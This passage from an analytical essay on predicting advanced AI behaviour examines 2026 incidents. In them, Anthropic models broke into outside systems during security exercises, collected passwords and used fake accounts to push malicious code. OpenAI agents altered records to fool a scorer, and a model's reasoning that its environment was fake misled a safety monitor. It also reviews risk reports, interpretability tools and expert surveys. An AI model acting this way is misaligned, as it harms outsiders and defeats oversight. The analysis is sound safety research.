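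Anthropic then added stronger signs of reality just before the model committed itself to uploading the package. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45% of them. If it had acted only when it did not acknowledge that possibility, and as readily as before, the rate should have fallen to about 6%:

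45% × (12/89) ≈ 6%

A false belief is therefore a poor explanation of what Mythos 5 did at that point. A careful person who thought there was a fair chance of harming strangers would have stopped to check.

When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is some evidence that the model was not pursuing its goal with complete indifference to harm, but it is not decisive, because the model might have concluded that an attack outside the exercise would not count towards it.

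The false-belief explanation fits the internal research model better. The model stopped in every rerun when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real, and in none when the statement was that they were simulated. But the model had formed its false belief that they were simulated by interpreting the evidence in a biased way. It classified only 31% of the evidence it had collected as signs of reality, whereas fresh copies classified 66% of the same evidence that way.

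Its decision to stop was also unusual. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment without changing anything, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that doesn't stop early may never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, so even with the finished model and a full record of its actions, nobody could say how long the attack would have lasted.

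Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. A direct prohibition from the person running the exercise cut it to zero. A human contractor might make the same assumption at first, but would probably not hold it for long. When Anthropic asked the model who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

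### Letting the model quit

When Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model quit in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without that encouragement. An agent that wanted the hidden information for its own sake would keep trying while there was still a way to get it.

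This is evidence against a strong desire for the hidden information, but not against a desire for a good score, since the instruction promised that quitting would not be penalised. The models collected passwords and access, and Mythos 5 briefly looked for money, but only to complete the exercise. These cases support the modest part of Bostrom's argument, that capable agents acquire whatever helps with the task. They do not support the prediction that agents will seek power in general, though the models may have had little use for power in tasks that lasted a day or so.

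The OpenAI agents did try to hide what they had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's finding that they had looked into ways of altering their own records because they expected a scorer to read them. An agent reasoning towards a high score would have an obvious motive to do this. Anthropic's models may have had less to gain from concealment, so the lack of it in four cases is weak evidence about how a model would behave if hiding something raised its score.

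### How long a reminder lasts

The best evidence for habit comes from a test in which Anthropic inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task did not name. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% with one turn in between and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

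The result is easier to explain if the model tends to continue whatever it has recently been doing. A person who respected the rule would still follow it three steps later, and an agent that cared only about its goal would have no reason to obey at first.

Mythos 5's assumption that nothing is real may have come from its training. In about 1 in 4,000 training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. In some of these tasks the intended solution was unavailable, and the model tried guessing passwords or inventing data. But this behaviour became less common as training continued, so the training did not consistently reward it, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

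Experiments that changed the training are more informative. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it a wider range of exercises that reward a model for accepting limits, such as by admitting that a task is impossible. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

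These experiments show that post-training matters a great deal, but not whether it works through habits or character, because the persona selection model also predicts that rewarding cheating will produce a character who cheats. The fading reminder distinguishes better between the two explanations. On the whole, Opus 4.7 behaved most like a person who had wrongly assumed permission, while habit best explains Mythos 5's behaviour. The research model seems to have had some of both problems.

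### One developer, one route, different behaviour

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and tested eight of its models on it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the other seven ranged from 12% to 39%, averaging about 26%.

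All eight models learned from text and then went through post-training at the same company. A forecaster who knew this, and knew how the other seven behaved, might have given Mythos 5 a 26% chance of serious harm on each run. The average Brier score would have been

0.82 × (0.26 − 1)² + 0.18 × (0.26 − 0)² ≈ 0.46

which is much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

A small decision about training probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in accepting limits and one without. The version without them did only slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, within the variation seen between training runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The developers did not foresee the consequences, even though they knew the full training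 process and could test the finished model. They had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

The percentages need careful interpretation because the program that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. A more serious problem is that the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, might behave better or worse in a real system than in the test. They did serious harm in about a third of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

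The same problem also arose when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, their good results are weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

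### Safe because aligned, or because limited?

A system can be low-risk because it is unable to cause a catastrophe, because it would not try, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, drew on all three to argue that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One can write the risk as a product:

risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

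Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of trying if it is able, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk of catastrophe is 0.05%. Given the same safeguards, a model that is certainly able but has only a 0.1% chance of trying poses the same risk. If the first model's successor has a 50% chance of being able, and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%. The second model's risk would not rise in this way, because it already has the ability.

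In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

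The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it removed nothing. If the reviewers are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence about the models' goals, and the reassurance will weaken as abilities grow. That could happen quickly, because time horizons are doubling every few months. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk to be low, this time from automated AI research. But it found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

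### Looking inside the network

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to inspect, but it can mislead. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation and the monitor therefore judged that no real harm was involved. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

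A network's internal activity might show what its written reasoning leaves out. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult and investigators need answers about current misbehaviour. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that only read text may miss more.

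The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Both earn a higher reward the closer the rebuilt pattern is to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activity, though the training doesn't directly reward it for being true. With this tool, the researchers found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested but didn't write this.

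Anthropic applied the tool to Mythos 5's incident. For 234 actions, the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the translated activity indicated that the surroundings were real. This might mean that the model had doubts it did not express. But the tool's translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Lindsey reports that monitors in regular use are now based on such translations, although they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

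Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had also given up ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025. Cammarata is more optimistic, and offers the working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, forecasters would still need to work out what the neurons do together, which has been the hard part for worms with only 302 neurons.

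Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, found a clear pattern of activity that accompanies cheating on tasks and built detectors for it. Such a detector could show that a model is cheating now, even without a full explanation of the cheating. It would help less in predicting whether next year's model will cheat, because a forecaster cannot inspect a network that has not been trained yet.

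### How common is this behaviour?

The four incidents came to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often models behave this way. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found nothing else as severe. The incidents comprised seven runs, or roughly one in 69 million, compared with 9 in 43 in the British tests. The first rate is so low partly because the model had no chance to reach the internet in most of those transcripts, whereas in the British tests it had that chance and was asked to attack something. Neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use, where Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely and its normal safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

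Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first search had picked out. Since Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one Claude-based monitor, this review could have missed a similar case.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic's July account was more favourable to its models than its September account, which followed closer study. The company has said it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It has since released the full Mythos 5 transcript and given METR access for an independent investigation, so outsiders can check some of its conclusions.

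Nobody can yet compare these models with an AGI made by evolution or by copying a brain, because neither exists. Researchers could put today's evolved coding agents through the same exercise, but those agents run on language models and would have the same habits. Existing emulations of animals could not attempt the exercise.

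## Expert surveys and forecasts

Most surveys of AI researchers are about when AGI will arrive. Few cover how it will behave, and even fewer cover whether that depends on how people build it. The relevant answers are useful to forecasters because they record what researchers expected before the events of 2025 and 2026, and enough time has passed to score several of the predictions.

### Surprising behaviour and hidden reasons

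In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed a survey to people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. It reached 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15%) answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each person got only some of the questions, and about 650 judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of these respondents, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. They thought it least likely that systems would take actions to attain power, the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

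The prediction that some AI systems would act in unexpected ways has already come true, but it was a very safe one. The question required only that some system do so, and Karl Sims's simulated creatures were already falling over instead of walking in 1994. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are a more serious example, but expecting surprises in general would not have helped anyone foresee them. It is less clear whether the break-ins count as attaining power, since the models collected passwords and gained access only to finish their exercises.

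Another 912 respondents considered whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices, which AI Impacts defined as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way that people can understand. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of the paper that 26% thought this very unlikely and 35% unlikely, while 20% gave it even odds and 20% thought it likely or very likely. The doubters look right so far, since Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled even one of Anthropic's monitors.

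For 2043, the median answer was an even chance that *at least some* systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The answers for 2028 were less hopeful, but the difference doesn't show that respondents expected progress, because the 2028 question was about *typical* systems.

### How wording and selection change the answers

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving random groups different versions of a question. When it asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answer was 17 years. When it asked for the probability by specific years, the answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast for machines being able to do every task was 2047, but the forecast for every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Wording could presumably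 shift the answers about surprising behaviour too.

The low response rate is another concern. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Suppose that 82% of the people who answered expected AI to reach goals in unexpected ways, but only 50% of those who didn't answer would have agreed. The figure for everyone invited would then be

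0.15 × 82% + 0.85 × 50% ≈ 55%

AI Impacts kept its invitations vague about the subject, offered $50 for taking part, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. One exception was authors with over 1,000 citations, who were only 69% as likely to take part, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). This makes a large bias less likely, but respondents and non-respondents could still differ in opinion for reasons unrelated to seniority or location.

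Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the risks may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about them more. Either way, a survey that attracted one group would misrepresent the field as a whole.

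### Would scaling current approaches lead to AGI?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of 475 people. According to TechSpot, 76% of those surveyed thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current AI models would lead to AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Staff at the companies that train frontier systems might have answered differently.

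The question was only about scaling current approaches, and it covered all of them, though people often cite the result as a vote against language models. Someone who expected AGI to be a language model with one important addition, such as a better memory, could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The 76% figure therefore doesn't show that researchers expected AGI to come from copying the brain or from evolution.

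If most surveyed researchers are right to doubt that language models will achieve AGI, then AGI will have some ingredient that current systems lack, and the behaviour of current systems is weaker evidence of how it will act. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists several candidates from the panel's report, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. Planning has improved since then, at least in software, where METR has found rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Steve Byrnes also thinks that language models lack continual learning.

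The majority's prediction may never be clearly confirmed or refuted, because there is no agreed definition of AGI and it is unclear what counts as scaling a current approach. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to train models to reason when the report came out, so a supporter and a critic of the 76% could both claim to have been right about the same future system.

### Neuroscientists on copying a brain

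In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and his colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists, including some memory specialists. About 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents disagreed about which physical details matter and how finely anyone would have to record them. The median respondent gave a 40% probability that somebody could in theory make a whole brain emulation from a preserved brain.

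That figure is easily misread. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* gave it as the probability that "we might one day be able to emulate a human brain". But someone could doubt that a preserved brain, which is only a snapshot, contains enough information for emulation and still expect emulation to succeed if recordings from a living brain were added. The survey's authors may also have influenced some of the answers. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, one of them explains that respondents read published findings about the best-tested preservation method before estimating how well it would work.

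The successes and failures of the fruit fly model fit both the agreement and the doubts. One neuroscientist at MIT's McGovern Institute argues that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to simulate a brain, and wants to add each connection's chemical signature and images of the whole animal's activity while it behaves.

The survey has a more basic limitation for predicting an emulation's behaviour: it was mainly about memory, whereas Bostrom's prediction by inheritance requires a copy to keep the original person's motives. An emulation might remember the original person's friends but no longer care about them.

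There seems to be no comparable survey about AI made by evolution. Forecasts that distinguish between routes mostly concern when AI will arrive rather than what it would want. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a review of models for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. One based on progress towards brain emulation had a median of 2064, one that estimated the necessary computing power from biology had a median of 2052, and one based on the rate of new insights gave a date after 3000.

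### A tournament with known answers

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

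| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each outcome as an event that either happened or didn't, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But the four mistakes were hardly independent, since anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

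The forecasters were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. For 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

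Later forecasts have often been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

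Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

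In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median date for it was 2050. A person who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40%, which readers can easily miss when a headline gives the date alone.

Not every group of forecasters has been too cautious. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier survey whose combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. A group's accuracy may therefore depend partly on how many people with that expectation happen to join it.

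### What experts thought language models could not do

Questions about mathematics came closer to testing beliefs about a particular route. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. If the chance were the same every year, that would make it about 7% within three years:

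1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 0.07

In August and September 2025, 277 LEAP experts estimated the probability that AI would meet an easier target, solving a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assisting in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those who gave low figures argued that current language models match patterns, while such problems require deep new concepts. Several thought AI would need "entirely new architectures" to succeed.

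About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

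A forecast of 10% for this has a squared error of 0.81. Some of the low forecasts also reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award and so push any award past 2027. Because Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof, it doesn't strictly meet AI Impacts' condition of no further human input. The argument about architecture still fails, because Claude, a language model with further training, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

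The experts were therefore wrong about what this route could do, but that doesn't tell us whether they are also wrong about what goals its systems will have. A good record of forecasting benchmark results doesn't show whom to trust on such questions either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. A survey asking which route to AGI is safest would show which answer is popular, and perhaps which outcome would surprise the field most, but nobody could score the answers until someone had built AGI by more than one route.

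### Could researchers have guessed emergent misalignment?

Asking people about an experiment before they know the result measures surprise more directly. Jan Betley and his colleagues did this before publishing their 2025 finding that training on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful. They showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results very surprising, particularly the model's praise for Hitler and hostility to humans.

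This guards against hindsight, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. It also suggests that the older idea of language models as simulators of characters hadn't led most of these researchers to expect the finding.

A rating of surprise is not a probability, so it can't be used to calculate a Brier score. In a stricter test, researchers would choose an experiment that nobody has run yet, explain the persona selection model to half of the forecasters, and ask all of them for the probability of each possible result. If the half who knew the theory scored better, that would be some reason to trust it as a way to predict what training on language does to a model.
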